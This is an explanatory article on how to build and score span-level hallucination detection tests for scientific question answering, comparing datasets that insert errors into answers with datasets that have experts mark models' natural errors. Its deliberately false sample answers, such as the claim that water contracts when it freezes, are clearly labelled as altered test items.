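# Building span-level hallucination detection tests for question answering in specialised scientific fields

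## What a span-level hallucination test contains

A span-level hallucination test is a collection of questions and answers for measuring how well a system finds errors in text written by a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models produce fluent prose whether or not the content is accurate. Researchers call a statement a hallucination if a designated source does not support it or if it is false, and the builder of a test has to decide which of these counts. A span is a continuous stretch of characters or words in an answer, defined by its start and end positions. The system being tested, called the detector, may be a small model trained for the purpose or a general chatbot instructed to act as a judge. It reads an answer, decides whether the answer contains an error and, in most of these tests, identifies the wrong words.

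### The parts of an item

One test case is an item. Take the question "Why does ice float?" and the correct answer that water expands by about 9% when it freezes. A builder can make a second item out of the first by changing one verb, so that water contracts. The two records might then look like this:

| Field | Clean version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Why does ice float? | Why does ice float? |
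| Answer | Ice floats because water expands by about 9% when it freezes. | Ice floats because water contracts by about 9% when it freezes. |
| Evidence | Water gains about 9% in volume on freezing, so ice is less dense than liquid water. | The same passage |
| Binary label | Clean | Hallucinated |
| Start and end of the error | None | 25, 34 |
| Error type | None | Reversal |
| Explanation | None | Water expands on freezing. If it contracted, ice would be denser than water and would sink. |

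The two numbers are character positions, counted from zero with spaces included. The word "contracts" begins at position 25, and position 34 is the first one after it.

*ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025) contains real items with this structure, made by altering answers to science questions from Reddit. One record in its public files has the question "Why are there no saltwater amphibians?" The original answer names an exception, the crab-eating frog, which keeps an osmotic equilibrium with seawater. The altered answer replaces "equilibrium" with "disequilibrium". The record includes a copy of the answer with tags around the changed words, which locate the error just as character numbers would.

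Items can also come from a model's own mistakes. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches documents and a language model answers from them. In one item, the evidence gives weeks 20 to 32 of pregnancy as the time for a 3D ultrasound and weeks 24 to 30 for the best pictures. The model's answer gave the wider range for the best pictures. Annotators marked that phrase, labelled it "evident conflict" (one of four error types) and wrote down the reason.

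Tests differ in how many of these fields they keep. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) merges six human-annotated datasets, 6,461 items in all, and reduces them to four main fields: question, context, response and a list of spans. It needs no separate field for the binary label, because an empty list means the answer has no hallucinated spans. Where a dataset lacked evidence, Huang and Lane used GPT-5 to retrieve some, so an item's context may not be a passage its annotators consulted.

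*HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) includes far more for each of its 4,000 Arabic questions: a model's answer, an expert-verified reference answer, a label and six candidate answers, one of which is correct. The 1,789 hallucinated answers also have character spans and written explanations; the other 2,211 answers are clean. An answer counts as hallucinated if it contains even one false date or invented quotation, even if its main point is right. Annotators followed a "minimal but complete" rule for spans, meaning enough text to identify the error and no unrelated correct text. In the ice example, that suggests marking "contracts" alone, though a second annotator might reasonably mark "water contracts". Some uses of such data don't require the spans. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), an open competition on the same corpus, scored only the yes-or-no verdict and the choice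 of the correct candidate.

Extra fields can give away the label. If only the hallucinated items had explanations, a detector could learn to tell them apart by their format. This is a construction artefact, a trace of how items were made that lets a detector guess the label without checking any facts. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026), a dataset of errors inserted into clean answers, guarded against it by using the same explanation prompt for clean and hallucinated items from the source where this risk arose.

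A claim is supported if it agrees with the designated source, even if the source is wrong, and factually correct if it agrees with what is true in the field. If the evidence passage had said only that ice is less dense than water, the 9% figure would be correct but unsupported.

A detector can do up to three jobs with an item: decide whether the answer contains an error (detection), point to the wrong words (localisation), and supply the right ones (correction). Wang and colleagues scored all three, and their results show that a correct verdict does not guarantee success at the other two. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave the right verdict on 67% of answers. When one scientific term had been swapped for another, it located the swap 47% of the time. When the researchers showed it the location and asked only for the right term, it succeeded in 28% of cases. This last figure probably understates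 its ability a little, because Wang and colleagues accepted only an exact match with the original wording.

### From one verdict to marked words

Many early detectors gave a single verdict or score for a whole text, so a page of sound chemistry with one wrong boiling point gets the same label as a page of nonsense. Huang and Lane point out that a user who has only the verdict must reject the whole response, while a user with spans can keep the supported parts and repair the rest. Spans also show when a detector reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. If a detector flags the altered ice answer because it marks the correct 9% as the error, a test that checks only the verdict will count this as a success.

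Much of the early work concerned news summaries. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) used 500 BBC articles, each with five one-sentence summaries, four by computer systems and one by a journalist. It counted a summary as hallucinated if it contained a span of one or more words that the article did not support, excluding paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the article. Three trained annotators marked each summary. For each system, between 73% and 79% of summaries contained at least one word that all three had marked.

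Unsupported material also appeared in 77% of the journalists' summaries. Journalists often add true background that the article leaves out, and a test that checks only for support in the article penalises them for it. Maynez and colleagues therefore ran a second round, in which annotators judged whether the systems' hallucinated summaries were true and could consult Wikipedia and Google. They concluded that over 90% of the additions from outside the article were erroneous, on a strict count that counted a summary as true only when all three annotators judged it true.

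The second round produced one judgement per summary rather than per span. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) criticised the annotations because they do not separate true additions from false ones, and because the marked span is often the entire summary when the summary misses the meaning of the article.

*Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation* (Zhou, Neubig and colleagues, 2020) made the marking of words an automatic task, in which a detector predicts whether the source supports each token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. One reason was that the standard scores of the time compared a text with a human-written reference, which is not available when a system is in use, and newer scores that needed no reference did not identify the faulty words. Another was that most faulty outputs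 were only partly faulty, and the rest was still good material for training.

For test data, Zhou and colleagues combined the marks of Maynez's annotators into majority labels and added machine translations of 250 Chinese sentences from patents and texts about COVID-19. They had no labelled training data, so they made their own. They deleted words from a correct sentence, had a language model fill the gaps without access to the source, and labelled the changed words as hallucinated. This automates the ice example, but a changed word may be a harmless synonym. They concede that the labels are not always right but found them good enough to train on.

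Both the task and the data are still in use. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) defines detection in nearly the same terms, except that each token gets a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. The old BBC summaries make up 1,995 of the items in SHAM-Bench, or 31%. Huang and Lane say the responses in their benchmark come from modern language models, which is hard to reconcile with that share because the systems that wrote these summaries date from 2020 or earlier.

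### Scoring a detector

Suppose a test has 100 items, half of them hallucinated and half clean. This is a balanced binary test. A detector flags some items and passes the others:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 35 true positives | 15 false negatives | 50 |
| Clean | 10 false positives | 40 true negatives | 50 |

A true positive is a hallucinated item that the detector flags, and a false positive is a clean item that it flags. Four scores are calculated from the counts.

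- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are hallucinated: 35 / 45 = 0.78.
- Recall is the share of hallucinated items that the detector flags: 35 / 50 = 0.70.
- Accuracy is the share of all items that it gets right: (35 + 40) / 100 = 0.75.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the lower of the two: 2 × 0.78 × 0.70 / (0.78 + 0.70) = 0.74.

On a balanced test of 100 items, a detector that flags everything has 50 true positives and 50 false positives. Its precision and accuracy are both 0.50 and its recall is 1.00, so its F1 is 2 × 0.50 × 1.00 / 1.50, or 0.67. Readers can easily overrate an F1 reported without this baseline, which a program can reach without reading the answers.

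In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o had a detection F1 of 0.67, the same as a program that flags everything, but its accuracy was also 0.67, well above that program's 0.50. The smaller GPT-4o-mini had a lower F1 than that program, at 0.52, but a clearly better accuracy, at 0.62. Neither score alone shows how cautious GPT-4o-mini was, but if half the answers in the test were altered, the two together imply that it caught about two in five of the altered answers and wrongly flagged about one in six of the clean ones.

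F1 is more useful when the unit is the word. Only about 11% of the words in SHAM-Bench are hallucinated, so a detector that passes every word is right about 89% of the time but has an F1 of zero. Huang and Lane chose F1 because the correct words, though the majority, do not dominate it. But flagging every word gives a higher F1 when more of the words are hallucinated, so a score has to be compared with that baseline. In early results from Zhou and colleagues, a detector scored 0.66 on both one system's summaries and another's translations. Annotators had marked 53% of the words in the summaries, so flagging every word would have scored about 0.69, slightly more than the detector. They had marked 18% of the words in the translations, so flagging every word would have scored about 0.31, far less than the detector.

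Scoring spans also requires a rule for how much the detector's span must overlap the annotator's to count as a hit. The choice of rule depends on how closely annotators agree on span boundaries.

### Why specialised fields are a distinct problem

Most adults have seen ice float, so they can work out that the altered answer is wrong: if water shrank as it froze, ice would sink. Everyday experience seldom exposes errors in a specialised field. Wang and colleagues give the false statement that mitochondria produce glucose through cellular respiration. Every term belongs to the subject and the sentence reads like a textbook, but respiration breaks glucose down. In the amphibian item, the error is entirely in the prefix "dis".

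Few people can check answers in specialised scientific fields. Niu and colleagues used only questions about daily life to make annotation easier, and hired graduates in English, communications and related subjects at $25 an hour. This approach is sensible for everyday topics such as ultrasound appointments but would not work for scientific ones such as osmosis. Zhou and colleagues' three bilingual annotators sometimes had trouble understanding patent texts, and their agreement on individual words was only moderate (a Fleiss's kappa of about 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), compared with about 0.8 on the BBC summaries. The difficulty of the patents may not be the only cause of the lower agreement, since annotators also found it hard to tell a bad translation from a hallucinated one.

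Bekhouche and colleagues recruited one specialist for each of their four subjects, so a single person was responsible for a thousand science items in the first round of annotation, which was followed by an independent check.

The sources are also technical. Whether an answer about ice is right can depend on a definition, a unit, the temperature at which someone took a measurement, or which of two things causes the other, and the annotator has to find and understand the passage that settles it. Bekhouche and colleagues revised or removed questions that had more than one defensible answer. This keeps the labels unambiguous but leaves out the parts of a science where specialists still disagree, which may be where readers most need help.

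### Three ways to build a test

A test builder needs answers with known faults and can get them in three ways. *Mycelium*, a survey of hallucination tests (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), calls the results synthetic, natural and semi-natural.

A builder can insert errors into good answers, as Wang and colleagues did, and know from the start where each error is. A builder can also collect answers that models gave in normal use and have people, preferably experts, mark the errors, as Niu and colleagues and Bekhouche and colleagues did. A third option is to elicit errors by creating conditions in which a model is likely to fail, as Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) did in *When Models Lie, We Learn*. They wrote questions from Wikipedia passages with GPT-4o's help, had other models answer them without the passages, and then had GPT-4o mark discrepancies between the answers and the passages.

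Each method has its defenders, and they part on four questions:

- Do inserted errors resemble the errors models make? Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, say they do not, and that tests built on them are deceptively easy.
- Can experts agree on what is wrong in an answer, and on where the error begins and ends?
- What counts as correct in a science, agreement with a chosen source or agreement with the truth as specialists understand it?
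- What does a score on such a test say about reliability in use, where errors may be much rarer than one answer in two?

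## The case for inserting errors into good answers

A builder who inserts an error starts from a good answer and changes a small part of it. The builder can choose the kinds of mistake, such as fifty wrong units and fifty reversed causes for a chemistry test, and knows where each one is before anyone reads the answer. Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHACE*, follow this principle for answers that chatbots compose from the output of software tools. Each of their errors comes from a single well-defined edit, and the location of the edit gives the error span without a separate marking step. They argue that when a large model writes a whole hallucinated answer instead, the errors are hard to locate and the style drifts.

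The unchanged answer also provides an error-free version for comparison. In the ice example, the two answers share the same topic and evidence, and differ only in whether they say "expands" or "contracts". A detector that ignores the facts and flags anything about physics would label both the same way and be right about exactly one, so its accuracy over a set of such pairs would be 50%. A collection of natural errors doesn't guarantee this. Models may make more errors on hard questions, in which case a detector could beat chance just by recognising which questions are hard.

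Insertion also takes little enough work to be done in bulk. *Beyond Document Grounding* has 74,285 newly made items, while each specialist who worked for Bekhouche and colleagues was responsible for a thousand. *SciHallu* (Hossain, Ray Choudhury and Alhoori, 2025) adds an ethical reason that applies especially to science. Inserting errors harms nobody, while a builder who looks for them in real papers will sometimes accuse researchers of mistakes they did not make.

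### How Wang and colleagues built ReFACT

ReFACT is the fullest worked example for science questions. Wang and colleagues wanted answers that people had written for real readers, so they used r/AskScience, a strictly moderated section of Reddit where members ask science questions and vote on the replies. They kept the top-rated reply to each question with a score of at least 4, then dropped pairs shorter than 500 characters or longer than 1,000, which left 10,282 question-answer pairs.

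The length limit was meant to exclude thin and rambling answers, but it also makes the items more comparable by keeping answers to a similar length. According to Huang and Lane, HaDeS, a 2022 forerunner with labels on individual words of free-form text, showed that the amount of surrounding text greatly affects how well a detector performs.

Gemma-2-27B, a Google language model that anyone can download, then made the changes through a chain of small prompts. Wang and colleagues first had it sort each answer's sentences into factual statements and everything else, and passed only the factual ones to the later prompts. For example, one answer to a question about the science of immortality includes the statement that each time a cell replicates, there is a very small chance of a copying mistake in its DNA. A statement like this can be wrong in two ways.

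To make a negation, the model reversed each factual sentence, for example by changing a very small chance to no chance. It put each reversed sentence back into the answer and picked the most convincing version. The prompt specified a false sentence that did not contradict the rest of the paragraph, since a contradiction would expose the error even to a reader who knows no biology.

To make a replacement, the model picked a key phrase, preferably a technical term that was absent from the question and hard for outsiders to judge, and changed it, for example from "your DNA" to "your RNA". It also changed later mentions of the term, because an answer that has RNA in one sentence and DNA in the next is easy to catch. As Wang and colleagues explain, 16.5% of items in the public files have more than one marked span because of these repeated changes, or about a third of the replacement items.

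Replacing a term with a synonym would leave the answer true, but the new term would still be labelled as an error. Wang and colleagues therefore used an entailment model, a small program trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, to remove replacements that meant the same as the original.

The prompts contain sample replacements for the model to imitate, and these vary in quality. In one, "mirror neurons" becomes "echo neurons". This is not a standard term, so a detector might flag it only because it is unfamiliar. Another changes the usual route of COVID-19 infection from the air to contaminated surfaces. Both routes are described in ordinary terms, so catching this error requires knowledge of the disease.

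ReFACT supplies no evidence passage, so it tests whether an answer is factually correct rather than whether a passage supports it, and a detector has to rely on its internal knowledge. Wang and colleagues argue that no single source could be a fair authority for all ten of their fields.

### Who checked the edits

Human annotators saw the question, the original answer and the altered one, and accepted the item if the altered answer was coherent, relevant, correctly tagged and false by the standard of scientific consensus. In the preprint, Wang and colleagues say that three annotators judged every item and that an item needed two votes to be kept. The published paper also describes a three-way consensus among annotators, but reports their agreement only for a random sample of 100 items that all three had judged.

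In one batch of 400 edits, 58% of the negations and 57% of the replacements passed review. According to the preprint, this was the last batch, made after several rounds of work on the prompts. So the builder knows from the start where each edit is, but still needs a reader to check whether it is an error. The final set has 527 negations and 474 replacements, 1,001 items in total. If the pass rate was typical, these came from about 1,700 attempts, and someone had to compare each attempt with its original.

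Wang and colleagues call the dataset "expert-annotated", but neither version of their paper gives the annotators' degrees, subjects or method of recruitment, so readers cannot check the description. The people who wrote the Reddit answers may well have been experts, but they did not annotate the dataset.

Non-specialists can do some of this work with a search engine. An unsigned web page, *New Annotation Guidelines*, covers a task very similar to ReFACT's, with the same labelling software and the same kinds of change. Under its rules, annotators look up unfamiliar terms with Google and ChatGPT, and skip the item if that fails. The page does not name ReFACT, and nothing confirms that ReFACT's annotators used it. Any project with such a rule would lose the items that a quick search cannot settle, which are probably the most valuable ones in a specialised field.

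The clean twins may also contain some errors, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Annotators used the original answers as their standard of comparison, but the accuracy of those answers rested mainly on votes and moderation. A detector that finds a mistake in an original answer loses a mark for flagging a clean answer.

### What the models scored

Wang and colleagues tested nine models on five tasks. The table gives the accuracy of the three strongest on average, apart from a smaller Gemma:

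| Task | GPT-4o | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a single answer | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Choose the correct answer of two | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Find the negated sentence | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Find the replaced term | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| Restore the original term | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Average of the five | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

The headline result, 0.54 for GPT-4o, is the average in the last row. It is easy to misread because a coin toss scores 0.50 on the first two tasks, while guessing scores close to zero on restoring a term. GPT-4o judged two-thirds of single answers correctly, but a reader who mistook 0.54 for a detection score would think it barely better than chance. The paper's text gives Gemma-3-27B a score of 0.44 for restoring terms, but only the 0.24 in its results table is consistent with the average of 0.52.

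Gemma-3-27B, a successor to the model that made the edits, had the best accuracy on single answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that a model may detect its own false statements more easily. Some of Gemma's four-point lead over GPT-4o could therefore come from its relation to the editing model.

For the localisation tasks, Wang and colleagues divided the number of characters shared by the model's span and the true span by the total number the two covered together, and counted a result of at least 0.5 as a hit. In the ice example, a detector that marks "water contracts" when the reference label is "contracts" scores 9 / 15 = 0.6 and passes. The models did much better at finding negations than replacements, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the more visible grammar of a negated sentence. But the models also had to return the whole sentence for a negation and the exact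 term for a replacement, which is a smaller target.

Of 5,826 wrong guesses about which term had been replaced, about 61% fell on words unrelated to the error, such as another technical term in the answer, and 91% shared no characters with the true span. The guesses came from seven Gemma and Llama models, so the 61% does not describe GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models still have this problem, citing a drop in the share of guesses on unrelated words from 67% to only 61% between models of 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. That comparison is between a small Gemma and a large Llama. Within the Gemma family, the share falls from 67% at 1 billion parameters to 52% at 27 billion, so size does seem to help somewhat.

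When Wang and colleagues showed GPT-4o both versions of an answer and asked which was correct, its F1 was 0.53, compared with 0.67 on single answers. This is the most surprising result, because one would expect a comparison to be easier.

Part of this drop probably comes from how the score was averaged. If a model must choose between one altered and one clean answer, every wrong choice is both a missed error and a false alarm, so precision, recall, F1 and accuracy should all be equal. GPT-4o's accuracy was 0.60, so an F1 of 0.53 must be a different kind of average, most likely over the two positions in which an answer could appear. The reported precision of 0.73 and recall of 0.59 fit this reading. A model that chose the same position nearly nine times in ten, regardless of the answers' content, would also get these scores.

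Accuracy is the safer measure to compare, and it changes less consistently across models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.60 and Llama-3.3-70B's from 0.67 to 0.50, but Gemma-3-12B's rose from 0.65 to 0.71. The finding that comparison is harder therefore holds for only some models.

All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025. The project's page lists nothing newer, and there appear to be no published ReFACT scores for models released in 2026. Other tests with inserted errors are only a partial substitute. Ivanov and colleagues found average span F1 scores of 66 for GPT-4o and, among later models, 66 for GPT-5.4-mini and 68 for Kimi 2.6. A far smaller model trained on their own data reached 79. But their items include the evidence, so the detector mainly has to compare two texts. ReFACT requires scientific knowledge, and newer models may have improved much more in that area.

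### Edits applied by a program

In a ReFACT negation, a language model rewrites a whole sentence and may change more than it needs to. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, the model returns only the exact words to remove, the false words to replace them and an explanation, and an ordinary program makes the substitution. For the ice answer, the model would return "expands" and "contracts", and the program would replace the first word with the second and record its position.

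The program rejects an edit if the original words do not occur exactly once in the answer, if the edit changes nothing or too much, or if a supposedly invented name already appears in the evidence. It also rejects edits containing telltale words such as "incorrect". Roughly half of the attempted edits to computer code passed these checks. Human reviewers rejected a similar share in Wang and colleagues' work, so a builder will probably need about two attempts per usable item with either method.

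Most of this dataset concerns software. The part closest to a science test has 5,355 items about computational linguistics papers, and half of the items contain errors. A model answered each question from five retrieved passages, and a further prompt inserted errors by changing a number, a method, a relation or a citation. An error here is a statement that the passages do not support. On these items, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored a span F1 of 0.60, while a 2-billion-parameter detector trained on edits from the same procedure scored 0.75.

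The gap was far wider on code because the general models kept flagging correct new code as unsupported. The trained detector scored 0.60 on code, and the best general model scored no more than 0.22. Training on thousands of edits made in the same way gave the trained detector an advantage it would not have in normal use.

*Beyond Document Grounding* reports a review of all 2,038 code items in its test set, in which a model flagged suspicious cases and the researchers settled them. They kept 2,015 items. Of 44 disputed errors, they upheld 41 and dropped three because the supposed error matched the original code. They also tightened 235 span boundaries, which may be about one in eight. A program can record which words it replaced, but some of those words may be correct. The items about research papers had only automatic checks.

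This dataset also shows that a test can balance clean and faulty answers without including both versions of each one. In its code part, each answer appears in only one version, clean or altered, and the two groups are almost equal in size. This design covers twice as many questions with the same number of items, but the builder can no longer be sure that clean and faulty items are equally difficult.

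### Reusing multiple-choice questions

Specialists in many fields have already written a large stock of deliberately wrong answers as the incorrect options, or distractors, in multiple-choice exams. Ziani (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering*, turned such questions into training data for a detector. About half of the questions appeared with the right option and the label "non-hallucinated", and the rest with one of the original distractors and the label "hallucinated". Multiple-choice collections supplied more than half of the 43,400 detection items.

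Ziani kept the exam writers' distractors instead of generating new ones because the originals are relevant, grammatical and designed to be mistaken for the right answer. The same conversion would work for a chemistry or physiology exam, without needing a model to invent errors or a reader to confirm that they are wrong.

The method is limited as a way to build a span-level test because the error is usually the entire option, so there is no smaller span to locate. Exam options are also much shorter than the explanations that chatbots write. To cover errors inside otherwise correct text, Ziani added longer answers from other sources and 5,000 items with small edits to quotations from scripture.

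A harder problem is that a wrong exam option can still be a true statement, because an exam asks for the best option while a binary item asks whether a statement is true. The distractors in a medical question about the best first treatment may be reasonable treatments, so a builder who shows one alone and labels it hallucinated may be mislabelling it. Ziani found a related case in the test data. When asked which verse of the Qur'an makes fasting obligatory, a model gave a different verse from the reference answer, but that verse also commands fasting.

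Ziani's detector correctly judged 93.5% of 600 test answers. This is weak evidence for the conversion method, because the training data also included 600 items from the collection that supplied the test, and the two sets may overlap.

### Altered paragraphs from research papers

SciHallu inserts errors into scientific writing instead of answers to questions. Hossain and colleagues took 66,552 paragraphs from 2,377 papers in computer science, health sciences, and the humanities and social sciences. The papers appeared between 2018 and 2021, before chatbots were common, so people almost certainly wrote the originals. The researchers randomly assigned each paragraph to one of four groups: no hallucination, or a hallucination at the level of the word, the sentence or the whole paragraph. GPT-4o-mini then wrote five versions of each paragraph.

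Hossain and colleagues' most useful idea in SciHallu was to have GPT-4o-mini edit the clean items too, making small changes that kept the meaning. The same model has therefore edited every paragraph. In ReFACT, the clean answer is entirely human and the altered one is partly written by a model, so a detector could use the model's style as a clue to which answer was altered.

How Hossain and colleagues chose among the five versions is more questionable. For hallucinated paragraphs, they favoured fluent versions that were least similar in meaning to the original and to the paper's abstract. This makes it more likely that the paragraph really changed, but it also selects the most blatant errors. Wang and colleagues did the opposite and had their model choose the most convincing falsehood.

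Three computer scientists reviewed 3,407 of SciHallu's more doubtful paragraphs and rejected only 129, or about 4%, compared with 42% of the edits in the ReFACT batch. The ReFACT annotators had to decide whether a statement was false, while the SciHallu reviewers had to decide whether a paragraph matched its label and the model's explanation of the change. A computer scientist can do this for a health paper by comparing the paragraph with the original. But a paragraph can differ from the original and still be true, so SciHallu's labels show only a lack of support from the source.

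The final set has 62,596 paragraphs. Its labels give the level of the hallucination but not character positions, though a builder could recover rough positions by comparing the two versions. Only 27% of the paragraphs are clean, so a program that flags everything would be 73% accurate. DeepSeek-Qwen-8B's overall accuracy was 70%. It flagged about 94% of the hallucinated paragraphs but also 93% of the clean ones, so its accuracy on a balanced set would be about 51%.

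### A recipe for a balanced set

The following procedure produces pairs of clean and altered answers in a specialised science, combining the better choices from these projects.

1. **Decide what counts as an error.** If it is lack of support, the evidence has to support everything in the clean answer, including the parts that nobody plans to change. The builders of *Beyond Document Grounding* had to add missing definitions to their evidence, because correct names would otherwise have looked invented.

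2. **Check the good answers first.** A specialist should read each one before any editing and discard questions with more than one defensible answer. Votes on a website are a useful filter but a poor substitute for this step.

3. **Set quotas for error types.** The list should come from mistakes that matter in the field, such as a wrong unit, a reversed cause, a missing condition or a confusion between two similar compounds. With enough items of each type, the builder can report separate scores.

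4. **Let a model propose the edit and a program apply it.** The program should reject ambiguous or oversized edits and save the position of every change. If a term comes up again later in the answer, change and mark those mentions too.

5. **Remove differences that have nothing to do with the facts.** Give the clean version a harmless edit by the same model, and check that it is still correct. Then compare the two groups for length and stock phrases. Ivanov and colleagues found that 99% of the items with one error type ended in a sentence beginning "Would you like". They reworded those endings and put similar ones into clean items. Where answers with unsupported additions were longer than clean ones, they kept the answer and added the missing support to the evidence, which turned the same text into a clean item.

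6. **Have specialists judge both versions without the labels.** Each specialist should see only one version of a given answer, and should mark the smallest stretch of text that is wrong. About half of the edits may fail at this stage or the previous ones.

7. **Drop both versions if either one fails.** This keeps the numbers equal without any later adjustment.

8. **Keep both versions in the same data split.** If the clean answer is in the training data and the altered one in the test, a detector can memorise the first and flag any departure from it. Ivanov and colleagues removed every training item whose source dialogue also appeared in the test. It is safer still to divide the data by source, so that all questions from one paper or textbook chapter stay together.

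9. **Decide whether the detector sees one version or both.** Someone using a chatbot has one answer and no twin, so the main score should come from single answers in separate sessions. A side-by-side test can be a useful supplement, but it tells the detector that exactly one answer is wrong. Show each pair in both orders, and report how often the detector chooses the first position.

10. **Score the pairs as well as the items.** Count a pair as correct only if the detector flags the altered version and passes the clean one. The figures from Wang and colleagues imply that GPT-4o flagged 66% of altered answers and passed about 68% of clean ones. Depending on how its mistakes were distributed, it got both versions right in anything from 34% to 66% of pairs. Calculate margins of error from the number of pairs, since two versions of one answer are not independent tests.

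## The case for having experts mark the errors models make

Some test builders collect the errors that models make in ordinary use, because errors invented by an editor may be nothing like those a chemist sees when asking a chatbot about a catalyst. They gather answers that models gave in the ordinary way and have experts in the field judge them. Niu and colleagues argued for using natural answers in 2024, when most hallucination datasets consisted of errors that researchers had provoked or written. They granted that producing errors this way is efficient but warned that the results can differ substantially from the errors models make on their own.

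Chen and colleagues also argue that a builder who inserts errors can't be sure which answers are wrong. The editing model may fail to make an answer false, and the supposedly clean answer may contain a natural error that nobody looked for. ReFACT was open to both problems, but its reviewers caught many failed edits, so the argument applies mostly to tests that skip human review.

### Seven properties of a good test

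Chen and colleagues, a group at Amazon, list seven properties that a hallucination test should have:

1. Natural errors. A model wrote each answer in response to an ordinary request, and nobody altered the answer or told the model to make something up.
2. Human-verified test labels. People decided which answers are wrong. Ideally these are many experts who all agree, and in any case the builder reports how many there were, what they knew and how often they disagreed.
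3. Long evidence. The answers draw on long documents, because people often use models this way and errors are hard to spot there.
4. Realistic training labels. The builder supplies labels with the kinds of mistake that a careless annotator or an AI judge makes, so that researchers can see how a detector copes with learning from them.
5. Both kinds of unsupported statement, those that contradict the evidence and those that go beyond it.
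6. Answers from several models, preferably current ones.
7. Several subject areas.

They call natural errors and human-verified labels the core properties that every test needs. Their case for human labels rests partly on an experiment in which they scored one detector, a language model shown three examples, against two sets of labels. Its F1 was 0.69 against human labels and 0.93 against labels from an AI judge. The judge made many of the same mistakes as the detector, so its labels made the detector look far better than it was.

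None of the 23 earlier datasets that Chen and colleagues reviewed has all seven properties, but according to their table, RAGTruth lacks only realistic training labels, which only their own dataset, TRIVIA+, fully provides. The seven properties do not include the span-level labels that matter here, and TRIVIA+ has labels for whole sentences. Chen and colleagues accept that finer labels may also be desirable.

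### What the specialist does

Bekhouche and colleagues give the fullest account of the expert's work in HalluTruthQA-4K. The expert first writes a question and a reference answer, and checks the answer against reference books. The two examples they list for science are general encyclopaedias, so the questions probably stay close to textbook knowledge.

Fanar-1-9B-Instruct, a small model built mainly for Arabic, then answers the question. Bekhouche and colleagues used a single model so that differences in style and ability between models would not complicate the results. The dataset therefore contains the errors of one small model and lacks the variety that Chen and colleagues ask for.

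The specialist reads the whole answer and decides whether any claim in it is false. A paraphrase is not an error if it keeps the factual meaning. For example, "water takes up more room as ice" would be an acceptable way to say that water expands when it freezes. A different level of detail, a different spelling of a foreign name and a date in another calendar are not errors either.

The specialist marks anything false. In one published item, the model was asked which chapter of the Qur'an has two places where the reader should prostrate. It named the right chapter and gave verses 18 and 29, but the second place is verse 77. The specialist marked only the number 29 and wrote an explanation confirming the chapter and giving the correct verse.

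The specialist marks each independent error as a separate span with its own explanation. A chemistry answer with a wrong boiling point and a wrong discoverer would therefore have two spans, even if both errors were in the same sentence. If the answer is nonsense or unrelated to the question, the specialist marks all of it.

The rule that a span should be minimal but complete addresses annotators' habit of marking too much text. *Enoki* (2026), which presents a hallucination detector, notes that they frequently mark a phrase that contains the error instead of the error itself. In RAGTruth's ultrasound item, for example, annotators marked eleven words, "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", though changing the two numbers would correct the answer.

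Of the 4,000 answers, 44.7% contain at least one error, compared with 46.4% of the science answers. About 22% of the hallucinated answers have more than one error span. Half of the spans are six words or shorter, but only 8% are a single word, so natural errors in this collection are usually somewhat longer than the swapped terms in ReFACT. In science, 93% of the spans directly contradict a known fact, for example with a wrong number, name or definition.

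Some errors may have no clear span. *MedHal-Loc* (2026), a test of how well detectors locate medical errors, took 40 false answers from an existing dataset and had three language models mark the wrong words. The models agreed closely with each other, but a human expert who checked 18 of the spans accepted only one in full. In most of these answers, the whole conclusion reversed the source's, so no single phrase was the mistake. *MedHal-Loc* treats this as a reason to insert errors instead of marking existing ones. One expert's check of 18 spans is thin evidence, and the short factual answers in HalluTruthQA-4K evidently caused less trouble. But builders whose questions ask for a study's conclusion should expect the problem.

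### Who annotates and who settles disputes

In HalluTruthQA-4K, two trained research assistants reviewed all the specialists' work, from the questions to the span boundaries. They nearly always agreed with the specialist on whether an answer was hallucinated (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement). On spans, the character-level F1 between specialist and reviewer was 0.88. These figures are high partly because the assistants reviewed finished records, and accepting someone's mark is easier than making the same mark independently.

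When an assistant disagreed with a label, the record went back for a ruling to the specialist for that subject, who had also written the question, approved the reference answer and labelled the model's answer. This keeps the decision with someone who knows the field, but if the specialist is mistaken, there is nobody of equal standing to correct them.

*Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content* (Li, Palfi et al., 2025) describes a competition run by the publisher Elsevier, in which specialists labelled claims from a research assistant's answers. *HalluMat* (Vangala, Mahmud et al., 2025) presents HalluMatData, a collection of model answers about materials science.

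| Dataset | Annotators | Training | Disputes | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalluTruthQA-4K, by Bekhouche and colleagues | One specialist per subject, then two research assistants | Not described | The same specialist decides | 4,000 answers with labels, spans and explanations |
| SciHal, by Li and colleagues | One specialist and a language model | Guidelines with a decision tree, and a trial phase | A second specialist labels the claim and a third decides | 3,592 training claims with labels and reasons, and 1,000 claims with hidden labels |
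| RAGTruth, by Niu and colleagues | Two graduates in English, communications or similar | Not described | A third review | 17,790 answers with spans and error types |
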